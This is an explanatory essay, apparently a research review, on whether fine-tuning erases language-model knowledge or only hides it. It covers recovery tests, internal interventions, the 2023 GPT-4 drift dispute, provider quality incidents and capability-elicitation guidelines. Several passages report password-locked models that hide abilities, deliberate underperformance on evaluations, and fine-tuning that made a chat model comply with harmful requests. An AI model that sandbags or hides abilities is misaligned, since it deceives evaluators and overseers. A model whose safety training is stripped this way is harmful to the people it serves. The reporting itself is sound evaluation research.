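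A never-learned model can also do well for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. *Probing via Prompting* describes a trained prefix that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its result on the real ones. The paper argues that such success need not come from the probe alone, because the probe should then do as well on any model. A capable language model may help a prefix learn even arbitrary labels. Similarly, a never-learned model might score 66% because it learns quickly from a few demonstrations, or because its pretraining covered something similar. If the control score is high, the test can't show whether the new model has lost the skill, and the tester needs a prompt that gives less help.

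Another option is to measure how much help the model needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, and Donoway and colleagues later did much the same for fine-tuning.

### An interval for the residual gap

Suppose the invented test had 1,000 questions, each asked once. With the better prompt, only the old model is right on 120 of them, and only the new model is right on 50. The other 830 questions don't contribute to the gap, because both models are right or both are wrong. The standard error of the 7-point gap is:

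√((0.12 + 0.05 − 0.07²) / 1,000) = 1.3 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 4.5 to 9.5 points. We can therefore be fairly confident that the better prompt didn't close the whole gap.

With 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1 to 15 points. This would not justify reporting full recovery, even though the interval includes zero, because a gap of 15 points would also fit the data. The tester can report full recovery only if the whole interval lies below the limit set in advance.

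Comparing the two scores question by question is more precise than treating them as if they came from separate tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired method wherever possible, with an adjustment for questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question narrows the confidence interval further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points with the unpaired method, 8 with the paired method, and 2 to 4 if the tester also averages many answers to each problem.

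The 65% also needs an interval, which is wide because both gaps are uncertain. Suppose that, with the original prompt, the old model alone is right on 280 questions and the new model alone on 80. If the errors in the two gaps are independent, the interval runs from about 51% to 79%. None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs, so they describe this new model and not the training method.

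### What each result permits

One successful prompt shows that prompting can elicit an answer. To prove by prompting that the answer has been erased, a tester would have to show that no prompt can elicit it, and there are far too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts.

An ability can also depend on a single unlikely prompt. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password could fail to elicit the ability thousands of times even though the model still had it. The paper also notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in ordinary models long after their release.

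Failed prompts are evidence about similar prompts. If a tester draws 300 prompts at random from those that customers write and none restores performance on the task, probably fewer than 1% of such prompts would. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, such as ones with demonstrations. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) calls the requirement to test the relevant kinds of prompt "coverage" and points out that it depends on more than sample size.

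Further training is a stronger test than prompting, but its failure doesn't prove erasure either. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* lists ordinary reasons why fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability, such as the tester having too few examples. It concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

The table applies once the tester has ruled out scoring errors. "With the controls" means the tester followed the protocol, the old model did well with the same prompts, and the never-learned model did much worse than the old one. If the never-learned model did about as well as the old one, only the middle column applies. The invented example is a partial recovery.

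| Result | Permitted conclusion without the controls | Permitted conclusion with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | The new model can match the old score with this prompt. The ability may have survived, or the help, luck or an outside source may explain the result. | The ability survived, to within the limit set in advance. The drop was an elicitation failure. |
| Partial recovery | This prompt gives a better score. How much of the drop was an elicitation failure is unknown. | Part of the drop was an elicitation failure. The residual gap may be erasure, or another prompt may close it. |
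| No recovery | These prompts didn't help. They might not have worked on the old model either. | These prompts work on the old model but not on the new one. Erasure is more likely than before the test, but not proved. |

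## How access is lost and how knowledge is erased

Even a well-controlled prompt test can't show what happened to the knowledge inside the model. Someone with access to the weights can measure what changed inside the model while its score fell. They can also reverse one of those changes, keep the rest of the training, and see whether the old answers return.

Measurements alone are weak evidence about what causes forgetting, because training changes many things at once. Reversing a change is a much better test of whether it caused the forgetting, but only some studies do this.

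### Weaker dependence on the instruction

Sun and colleagues recovered most lost answers with suffixes found by search, then investigated why the original instruction no longer worked. They calculated an attribution score, which estimates how strongly each layer of the model depends on the instruction while the model produces a rationale. In models that had forgotten a task, wrong rationales generally had lower scores than correct ones, most clearly in the layers nearest the input.

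This fits their view that the instruction has lost its connection to an intact ability. If the model is sorting Maria's sentences by topic, a request to choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction should have little effect on what it writes. But the score would presumably also be low if the ability were gone, because a model that can't compare sentences and writes about health instead isn't using the instruction much either.

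They also measured the gap between the score for each model's own rationale and the score for a correct rationale by Llama3.1-70B. The gap was generally larger after forgetting, although in some layers it was smaller. The measure doesn't include the gap's direction, so it can't show that dependence fell. The model's rationales before forgetting were also correct, and we would expect two correct rationales to get more similar scores than a correct one and a wrong one. To test the cause, researchers could strengthen the instruction's influence inside the forgetting model, for example by increasing attention to it, and check whether the answers improve.

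### A vector that carries the task

Jiang and colleagues did change the model's internal state, using function vectors. A function vector is a list of numbers that summarizes a task, such as finding the opposite of a word. It comes from the model's attention heads, and the extraction has four steps:

1. Give the model many prompts with solved examples of the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
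2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model usually gets the next question wrong.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Do this for every head.
4. Take the ten heads with the largest rises and add up their averages.

Like Sun and colleagues, they assume that the input activates an ability, which then produces the answer. Training could damage the ability, or leave it intact but make the input less likely to activate it. They attribute forgetting mainly to the second effect.

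Part of their evidence is that, as a model learned one task after another, the function vectors of its old abilities moved away from their original values when performance fell and moved back when it recovered. For HellaSwag in one training sequence, the correlation between this shift and performance had an R² of 0.873.

The interventions are more informative. Adding HellaSwag's original vector to the fine-tuned model's hidden state (the numbers one layer passes to the next) raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average. In another test, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised HellaSwag accuracy from 39.5 to 49.1. Both gains are the best results from five layers, so they probably overestimate the effect a little.

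Subtracting the vector gives better evidence that the ability survived than adding it does. The original HellaSwag vector comes from prompts full of HellaSwag examples, so adding it resembles giving the model demonstrations, and it might help even a model that has forgotten nothing. Several of the same researchers had already seen this in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), where a similar vector improved the original model's zero-shot performance on some tasks. In their main example, adding the vector raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 24% to 68%, and removing it from a model that was doing well lowered accuracy from 52% to 0%. Guessing gives 20% on this five-option test, so the model without the vector had probably stopped giving valid answers.

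The 2024 paper also compares two ways of testing the same knowledge. A model can complete "The capital city of Japan is" with "Tokyo", or follow an instruction to pick the number of the right answer from a list. After Llama2-7B-Chat had trained on a series of new tasks, its average accuracy was 10.24 points lower with instructions but 1.93 points higher on completions. Sun and colleagues object that the model was trained on instructions and then tested on completions. This objection is fair for skills, but a model can hardly complete a sentence with the right capital if it has lost the fact.

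In 2025, Jiang and colleagues also trained models with a method that penalized changes to the function vectors and kept the model's outputs close to those of the earlier model with the vector added. For Llama2-7b-chat, adding this method to existing training methods raised zero-shot scores on general tests by 5.44 points on average and five-shot scores by 17.52. The five-shot scores had fallen furthest, so there was more room for them to improve. Because the method also constrained the outputs, we can't credit the whole gain to stable vectors.

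### The first 150 steps

Zheng and colleagues restored nearly all their model's facts about invented people by retraining it on data about other people. To find out what had hidden those facts, they then compared how different stages of training changed the weights. An angle near zero between two changes means both moved the weights within the same set of directions, and an angle near 90 degrees means they moved the weights in unrelated directions.

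The first 150 steps of training on new people moved the weights in nearly the same directions as Task 0, the earlier training that taught the model to answer questions. Later steps moved them in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input and in the input embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. The paper concludes that the first 150 steps undo the task alignment from Task 0.

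The angles alone can't show undoing, because moving backward along a line gives the same angle as moving further forward. But at the start of the new training, the changes that reduced errors on the new questions increased errors on the old ones. Together with the angles, this makes undoing a reasonable interpretation.

They also tracked the main direction in which the model's hidden states varied. It shifted during Task 0, early in the new training, and again later. The two shifts during the new training nearly canceled out, which they take as a sign that the two tasks need compatible alignments. Yet the model still got most of the old questions wrong at the end, so restoring this direction was not enough to restore access.

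Their remedy was to freeze the bottom layers during the new training. The table shows accuracy afterward.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Train all the weights | 11.18 | 99.91 |
| Freeze the bottom 7 layers and stop early | 44.22 | 99.93 |
| Train all the weights, with 20% of the old data mixed in | 76.93 | 99.87 |

Freezing did much better than the other methods that needed no old data. The best of those reached 22.60 and learned the new facts as well as freezing did. Freezing still prevented only about 37% of the loss, so changes in the upper layers alone can cause most of the damage. Freezing may also push more of the learning into those layers. Locating the damage in ordinary training would require training all the weights and then restoring only the bottom layers to their old values.

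The safety results are similarly ambiguous. Training a Llama-2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity raised its compliance with harmful requests to 99.80%. With six layers frozen, the rate was 1.15%. The frozen model may have kept its old alignment, or it may have failed to learn the new identity. In a test of inserting new facts, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.47% to 51.49%, while freezing one layer after the first batch of facts raised it to 70.88%.

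### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found a case in which continued training on new facts brings old ones back. They taught a small transformer about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, with facts such as birthplace and employer. They split the possible answers in half between the groups, so that people in A might come from Boston or Chicago, for example, and people in B from Denver or Miami. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, without showing it the old groups again.

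Recall of A's facts collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, and then slowly declined. Recall of B's facts dropped only slightly during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups' facts declined slowly, without a collapse.

Performance on A can't have returned through relearning, because the new data contains none of A's facts. A ranking test confirms that the model still held most of them. When its performance on A was lowest, it ranked the correct answer first among A's possible answers for 86% of A's facts. For someone from Boston, it would still rank Boston above Chicago, but it would give a higher probability to Denver, which isn't one of A's possible answers.

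### Why the old facts come back

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory, which links keys to answers. A key stands for a question about a particular person:

kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

The vector μ is common to all keys, like the wording "The hometown of … is". The vector eᵢ is specific to fact i, like the person's name, and α determines how much the keys have in common. The memory turns a key into a hidden state and then into probabilities for the answers:

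hᵢ = W₁kᵢ

pᵢ = softmax(W₂ × normalized hᵢ)

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Normalization rescales every hidden state to the same length, roughly as normalization layers do in a real transformer.

Because all keys contain μ, learning a new fact also moves the hidden states of old ones. For an old fact a, the movement is approximately:

dhₐ/dt = −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

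The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. If all the new answers lie in B's half, the error signals align, and every old hidden state moves in the direction that favors that half. This common shift hides A's answers but largely preserves the differences between old facts. If the new answers come from both halves, most of the shift cancels out.

The central equation describes how the size of the common shift, s, changes during training:

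ds/dt = α√d × σ × (σ × g − s × m) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state, and σ is the length of the part specific to each new fact. The margin g measures how much the common direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and m measures the same for the fact-specific parts.

The factors outside the first bracketed term are positive, so that term determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. At the start, the specific parts of the new facts point confidently to wrong answers, so m is negative and the shift grows. This growth also helps because normalization fixes the total length, so a larger common part leaves less room for the misleading specific part. Once the model has learned which answer belongs to which new person, m becomes positive. The common part now leaves less room for useful information, so training reduces it,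 and A's facts become readable again as a side effect.

For example, let σ be 1, s be 2 and g be 0.1. If m is −1, the bracketed term is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, and the shift grows. If m is +1, it is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the equation is ds/dt = α × g, which has no term that pulls the shift back. In simulations without normalization, the old facts never returned.

The recovery is incomplete because the pull weakens as the model stops making errors on the new facts, and because W₂ keeps some of its bias toward their answers. It is also incomplete because each old hidden state drifts in its own way, toward the answers of new facts with similar keys. When the simulated memory got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. This drift causes the slow erosion, and nothing in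 the equations reverses it.

Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the erosion. When the experimenters removed the shared part of every update during training, there was no collapse. But after 5,000 steps the memory recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary training. Similarly, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

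### Removing the shift from trained models

If the explanation is right, removing the common shift from a real transformer should bring the old facts back. For each type of fact in A, such as birthplaces, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in each possible answer's score since the start of fine-tuning. When they subtracted this average from the scores for every person, the collapse disappeared. In a transformer with MLP blocks (a standard component that processes each token separately), accuracy at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

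The correction uses scores from before the fine-tuning, but it doesn't supply the lost answers, because it makes the same adjustment for every person in A and so can't indicate who came from Boston and who from Chicago. Each question had between 127 and 221 possible answers, about half of them for A. A model that knew only which half contained the answer would guess correctly about 1% of the time. This rules out leaked answers far more convincingly than the suffix searches could.

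The researchers also restored groups of weights to their old values to see which ones accounted for the shift. In a transformer without MLP blocks, restoring the attention weights that determine what information the heads pass on removed 84% of the shift. Restoring the weights that determine where attention goes removed 11%, and restoring the input embeddings removed 2%. In the version with MLP blocks, those blocks and the attention weights that determine what the heads pass on each accounted for about half of the shift.

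Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by that point. With 125 new people instead of 500, it had learned 89% of the new facts by the bottom. The 150 steps in Zheng and colleagues' experiment are therefore unlikely to be a general rule.

A pretrained language model is a harder test because its old facts come from ordinary text and people ask about them in many ways. The team tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 facts, and it recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on either invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or real products and their manufacturers.

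This time they edited the weights. For each of 112 weight matrices, they calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest single direction, which accounted for about 15% of the change by squared size. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, unedited | Old, top direction removed | Old, random direction removed | New facts, unedited | New, top direction removed |
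|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

Without any edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training on invented people, but never during training on real products. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. The common direction therefore remains useful, and training never removes it. Shared structure that helps a model learn new facts may also keep old ones hidden. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

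### What a removed direction proves

A prompt that restores the answers doesn't show why the old one failed, since it may help for an unrelated reason. Removing a direction tests the cause because the questions stay the same. If the answers return, that part of the training was preventing them. Removing a direction can also restore answers when no known prompt does.

But the tester needs the old weights to calculate the change, so subtracting all of it would restore every old answer, even if training had erased them all. Suppose a fact depended on a single weight, which training changed from 5 to 0. The change is −5, and subtracting it restores the fact even though the trained model contained no trace of it.

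The method is therefore evidence of survival only if the removed part is too simple to contain the individual facts. The average in the small transformer is clearly simple enough. The part removed from OLMo probably is too, since it is only one direction from each matrix, but the edit affects 112 matrices at once. The random control can't show whether it is simple enough, because a random direction isn't part of the change made by training. A better control would remove other directions from that change, with the same total size.

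The edit might also work by simply undoing some of the training, since it lowers recall of the new facts. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited model with an earlier version that knew equally many new facts. When both knew 21% of the new products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the earlier version recalled 81%. When both knew 34%, the figures were 88% and 73%, and when both knew 66%, they were 79% and 72%. For the products, this rules out the explanation that the edit simply undoes training.

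It doesn't help with the most striking result, the rise from 28% to 77% at step 80. At that point the edited model got only 1% of the facts about invented people right, much like a model that had barely begun training. A ranking test like the one used on the small transformer would help here because it needs no old weights. If the correct answers still ranked first among answers of the same type, the facts must have survived in the trained model.

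### When learning new facts damages old ones

The best candidate for real loss of knowledge comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They sorted facts by whether a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could recall them under many different few-shot prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts it recalled reliably and 8,000 it could not recall, and tested it on other facts it had recalled reliably before fine-tuning.

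Accuracy on these held-out facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the drop came from learning unknown facts rather than from learning to answer questions. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

To find out why, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After the model was trained on a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. This suggests that limited capacity alone doesn't explain the loss, because the codes should then have lowered accuracy as much as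 the names did.

The effect was gradual in smaller experiments with 10,000 facts. The table compares four kinds of name by how closely the original model's internal representations of them resembled those of real cities.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
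| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues also explain this with an associative memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the scores for Milan's country in proportion to the overlap between the two keys:

change in score = learning rate × effect of the new answer × key overlap

Bergadena overlaps heavily with Milan, so its push toward Greece also raises Greece relative to Italy as the answer for Milan. A code pushes just as hard toward Greece but affects Milan less because the two overlap little. Enough pushes like Bergadena's can make the model give the wrong country for Milan.

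Self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version, reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points. A penalty on changes to the weights did not have this effect in the experiments with invented places. Both experiments test prevention, so they don't show whether the facts are gone from the damaged model. The paper acknowledges that some of the errors may reflect impaired recall. Repeating the original few-shot tests on the fine-tuned model would be a straightforward recovery test.

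Such a test seems worth doing, because in the experiments with OLMo, removing one direction recovered most of the old facts that training on real products had hidden. But recovery may be smaller here, because the old and new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' data concern the same relations, and many share the same answers, such as countries. The old facts therefore resemble group B more than group A. In the simple memory, group B declined mainly through changes to individual facts, and removing the common shift barely helped.

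### When the output itself breaks down

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, report failures that look much more like destruction. They tested knowledge editing, which inserts a fact by directly changing a model's weights, and applied up to 500 edits in succession. After edits with the MEMIT method, two Llama-3 models recalled none of the inserted facts. Almost none of their output consisted of English words or numbers, and one published answer to "How old is Mike Rivera?" is a row of commas.

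When a model writes only commas, we can learn very little from its output about which facts it still stores. The damage may affect a component that every answer depends on while leaving many facts intact. Many of the test questions were also about invented people whose ages the edits had supplied, so the scores don't measure what happened to the models' original knowledge. Recall was zero even for the most recent edits, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether these two models ever learned the new ages.

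Gu and colleagues tried only paraphrased questions, which aren't a suitable recovery test for this kind of failure. A tester could instead compare the probabilities of several candidate answers, or remove the largest direction from the accumulated edits and see whether the model writes sentences again. If it also produced known facts again, the row of commas would reflect a very severe loss of access.

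Their paraphrases are more informative for another editing method, AlphaEdit. A DeepSeek-R1 model edited with AlphaEdit gave the inserted answers to 97.9% of earlier questions in their original wording, but its accuracy on paraphrases was 93 percentage points lower. The model might answer "How old is Benjamin White?" correctly and fail on "What is Benjamin White's age?" The fact was clearly in the weights, but a tester who asked only the second question would have seen no sign of it.

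### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Most of these studies attribute at least part of forgetting to a change that affects many answers at once. Palit and colleagues suggest that their common shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe. Palit and colleagues' account of erosion also agrees well with Kaplan and colleagues' finding, since in both cases an old fact is damaged most by new facts with similar keys.

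Findings conflict on whether similarity makes forgetting worse. Jiang and colleagues found more forgetting when the function vectors of the old and new tasks were less alike, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found more when the old and new subjects were more alike. These results can both be right, because the first concerns tasks and the second facts within a task. A model may activate the wrong function when a task is unfamiliar, and recall the wrong fact when a name looks familiar. If so, a single measure of similarity is unlikely to predict forgetting in general.

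They also disagree about where the damage occurs. Zheng and colleagues emphasize the bottom layers and the input embeddings, but restoring the embeddings removed only 2% of the shift in Palit and colleagues' transformer. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the MLP blocks caused almost as much forgetting as training the whole model, while training only the attention weights caused little. But the model trained only on attention learned just 1% of the new facts, so it had little to interfere with the old ones, and the comparison doesn't show that old facts disappear in the MLP blocks.

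The results on invented biographies conflict more seriously. In Palit and colleagues' small transformer, recall collapsed only when the new answers came from one half of the possible answers. Zheng and colleagues describe no such division in their data, yet their model's recall of old facts also collapsed and barely recovered, so a common shift toward one group of answers can't easily explain that collapse. One difference is that Zheng and colleagues taught the facts first and the question format later, while Palit and colleagues taught everything in one stage. Training the small transformer in two stages, with new answers from both halves, would show whether losing a recently learned question format is enough to cause a collapse without a shift toward particular answers.

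## Judging models that can only be queried

Most people who suspect that a model has got worse can only use it through an app or an API, a connection that lets a program send prompts and receive answers. The provider keeps the weights private and may have withdrawn the old version. It can also change the hidden instructions sent with each prompt, the amount of reasoning the model does by default, or the computers it runs on. A lower score may therefore have nothing to do with training.

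### The dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its March release. OpenAI offered dated versions of its models, called snapshots, so outsiders could ask an older and a newer version the same questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows the success rates on the two tests that caused the most argument.

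| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (500 questions) | 97.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 86.8 |
| Code accepted exactly as written (50 problems) | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |

The prime-number prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether 17077 is prime, which it is, the March version of GPT-4 wrote out four steps and reached the right answer. The June version wrote only "No". Across all the questions, GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters in March to about four in June.

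Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered yes would score 100%, and one that always answered no would score zero, whether or not either could do the arithmetic.

Another test used 500 numbers that weren't prime, each the product of two primes, with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime too, while the June version almost always said they weren't. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Much of the apparent collapse was a change in which answer the model guessed. The March responses looked like reasoning, but in one of them the model listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor and then gave an answer without doing any of the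 divisions.

The code test had a different problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and LeetCode, the programming site that judged the answers, rejected them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. A later version of the paper reported that, with the extra text removed, the March version of GPT-4 solved 52% of the problems and the June version solved 70%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 46% and 48%. Formatting therefore explains the whole reported decline. The improvement in GPT-4 is less certain because it amounts to nine of 50 problems.

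GPT-4 had still stopped working for a developer whose software ran the code without removing the marks, and both sides in the dispute recognized this. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had written about changes in a service's behavior. Zou later said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

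### What the dispute left open

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability. They were right about these two tests, but that isn't evidence that nothing was lost. They also argued that models acquire their capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly affects whether those capabilities show, so capabilities should stay largely the same. Later experiments, such as those of Kaplan and colleagues on facts, make this assumption less safe, because fine-tuning can at least greatly impair recall.

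In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarized their finding as "Slightly different prompts needed to elicit capability." This fits the code test reasonably well but not the prime number test, where their own results suggest that neither version could do the task, so there was no lost ability for a new prompt to restore. Their article doesn't report trying other prompts on either test.

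The later version of the paper contains a better test of reasoning, in which the models had to count happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1. The right count varied from question to question, so a model couldn't answer them all correctly by always giving the same number.

| GPT-4 | March | June |
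|---|---|---|
| Without a request for step-by-step reasoning | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| With the request | 83.6 | 35.2 |

Here, asking the model to reason raised its score by 56.6 points in March and only 3.2 in June. The June version did no worse than the March version when neither was asked to reason, so its lower score with the request seems to come from how it responded to it. It may have skipped the steps, as it did with the prime numbers, in which case this was an elicitation failure. Or it may have become worse at carrying them out. A tester could have distinguished these explanations by asking both versions to write down each sum of squares before giving the count.

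The same paper shows that formatting can easily exaggerate a change in either direction. One instruction-following test required a yes or no answer in square brackets, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. In the published example, the June version put its answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4 appeared to improve from 1.2% to 37.8%, but at least some of the March failures were correct answers that the search program couldn't read.

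### Declines that began outside the weights

The 2023 comparison used two snapshots that OpenAI had identified as different. Users of an app often have only their memory of how well it used to work, and providers have since traced several reported declines to causes that did not change the weights.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic blamed three faults in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and that the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet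 4 requests in the worst hour.

A fault like this is hard to detect from a score. If it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the 16% of requests it affected, overall accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, and only for that hour. On a test of 200 questions, sampling error alone is about six points in either direction.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool, Codex, that autumn. Tibo and the Codex team (2025) report in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found no single large cause, but that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and performance fell each time the tool replaced a long conversation with a summary. A bug in token selection had also made the model switch languages mid-answer, in one case from English to Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so someone who ran 100 sessions would have had at most a 22% chance of seeing it.

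The team also ruled out some plausible causes. The text sent to the model had accidentally gained two extra line breaks, but these did not affect performance, and neither did two months of changes to the prompt. A user who noticed the line breaks might easily have mistaken them for the cause.

Anthropic gives a more detailed account of complaints from the spring of 2026. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had reported a decline in quality, which *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces to three separate changes.

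| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition in sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Hidden instruction that limited the length of responses | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

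Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained the change. The other two effects were unintended. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

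### What users could and couldn't have known

Anthropic says that none of the three changes affected its API. In April 2026, a user could have sent the same programming tasks through the app and the API, with reasoning effort set to high in both. If the API still gave good answers, the weights were probably not the cause of the problem. But someone who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed correct complaints.

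Users could also have found two of the three causes from inside the app. They could have set the effort back to high with one command and checked whether performance recovered. Comparing a new session with one resumed after an hour would have exposed the deleted reasoning. Users could not switch off the third cause, the hidden length limit, within the app. Anthropic introduced that limit the day it released Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse answers that week had good reason to blame the new model.

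The complaints were real evidence of a problem, but users couldn't infer the cause from them, let alone conclude that Anthropic had retrained the model or that the model had lost knowledge. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, so a provider's clean test results aren't strong evidence against users' reports.

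An API can also have faults. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) and listed three of its API services as affected. The first notice gave no cause and didn't specify whether the problem was the quality of the answers, their speed or failed requests. Anyone who tested the model that day should have repeated the test before drawing conclusions about it.

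### When a low score looks like a missing ability

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something at all, often something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. If testers fail to elicit an ability, the model can look safer than it is. UK AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model might also underperform on purpose.

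The guidelines that METR published in March 2024 set out how much effort testers should make before they treat a failure as real:

- They should give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, the best tools available and room to reason.
- They should work on practice tasks until they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing.
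- They should apply the whole procedure to a well-known model, to check that it gives a sensible score.
- They should read every test run that fell short of full marks and describe why it failed.
- They should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

METR also lists warning signs. For example, a low success rate on easy tasks may mean that the elicitation is poor. Another sign is a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test.

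UK AISI's checklist is similar. It requires a baseline and instructs researchers to try every prompting technique that could help, and to look for and fix egregious failures. It also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, because an amateur with a chatbot can't do everything a well-funded team can. The institute has also begun to analyze the thousands of transcripts its tests produce, and *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) gives early results.

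This advice is sensible, but METR calls its own recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and hadn't tested them experimentally. The advice depends heavily on testers correctly judging which failures are spurious, meaning easy to fix and unrelated to the underlying ability. METR acknowledges elsewhere that testers who mistake real failures for spurious ones will overestimate the model's ability.

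METR counts failures of simple formatting as spurious, so in the GPT-4 dispute an evaluator would score the June version's code at 70% rather than 10%. The prime numbers are less straightforward. METR has a separate class, tradeoffs, for mistakes that are easy to correct on one task but where the correction may cause trouble on others, such as attempting mental arithmetic when the model could write a program. An evaluator might therefore let GPT-4 run code, and the model would presumably then identify primes very well.

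Good performance with outside tools would show what someone could do with GPT-4, but it would reveal almost nothing about what changed between March and June. A capability evaluation allows outside tools because it looks for the best performance anyone could plausibly get, whereas a recovery test has to rule them out as the source of the answers.

Testers with only API access may be unable to do the requested fine-tuning. Their report should state this limit, along with the number of prompts and attempts and the tools allowed. For example, it might say that the model solved 4 of 200 tasks with twelve prompts, five attempts at each task and no fine-tuning. Readers can then judge whether a determined user would be likely to do better.

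### How to run a query-only test

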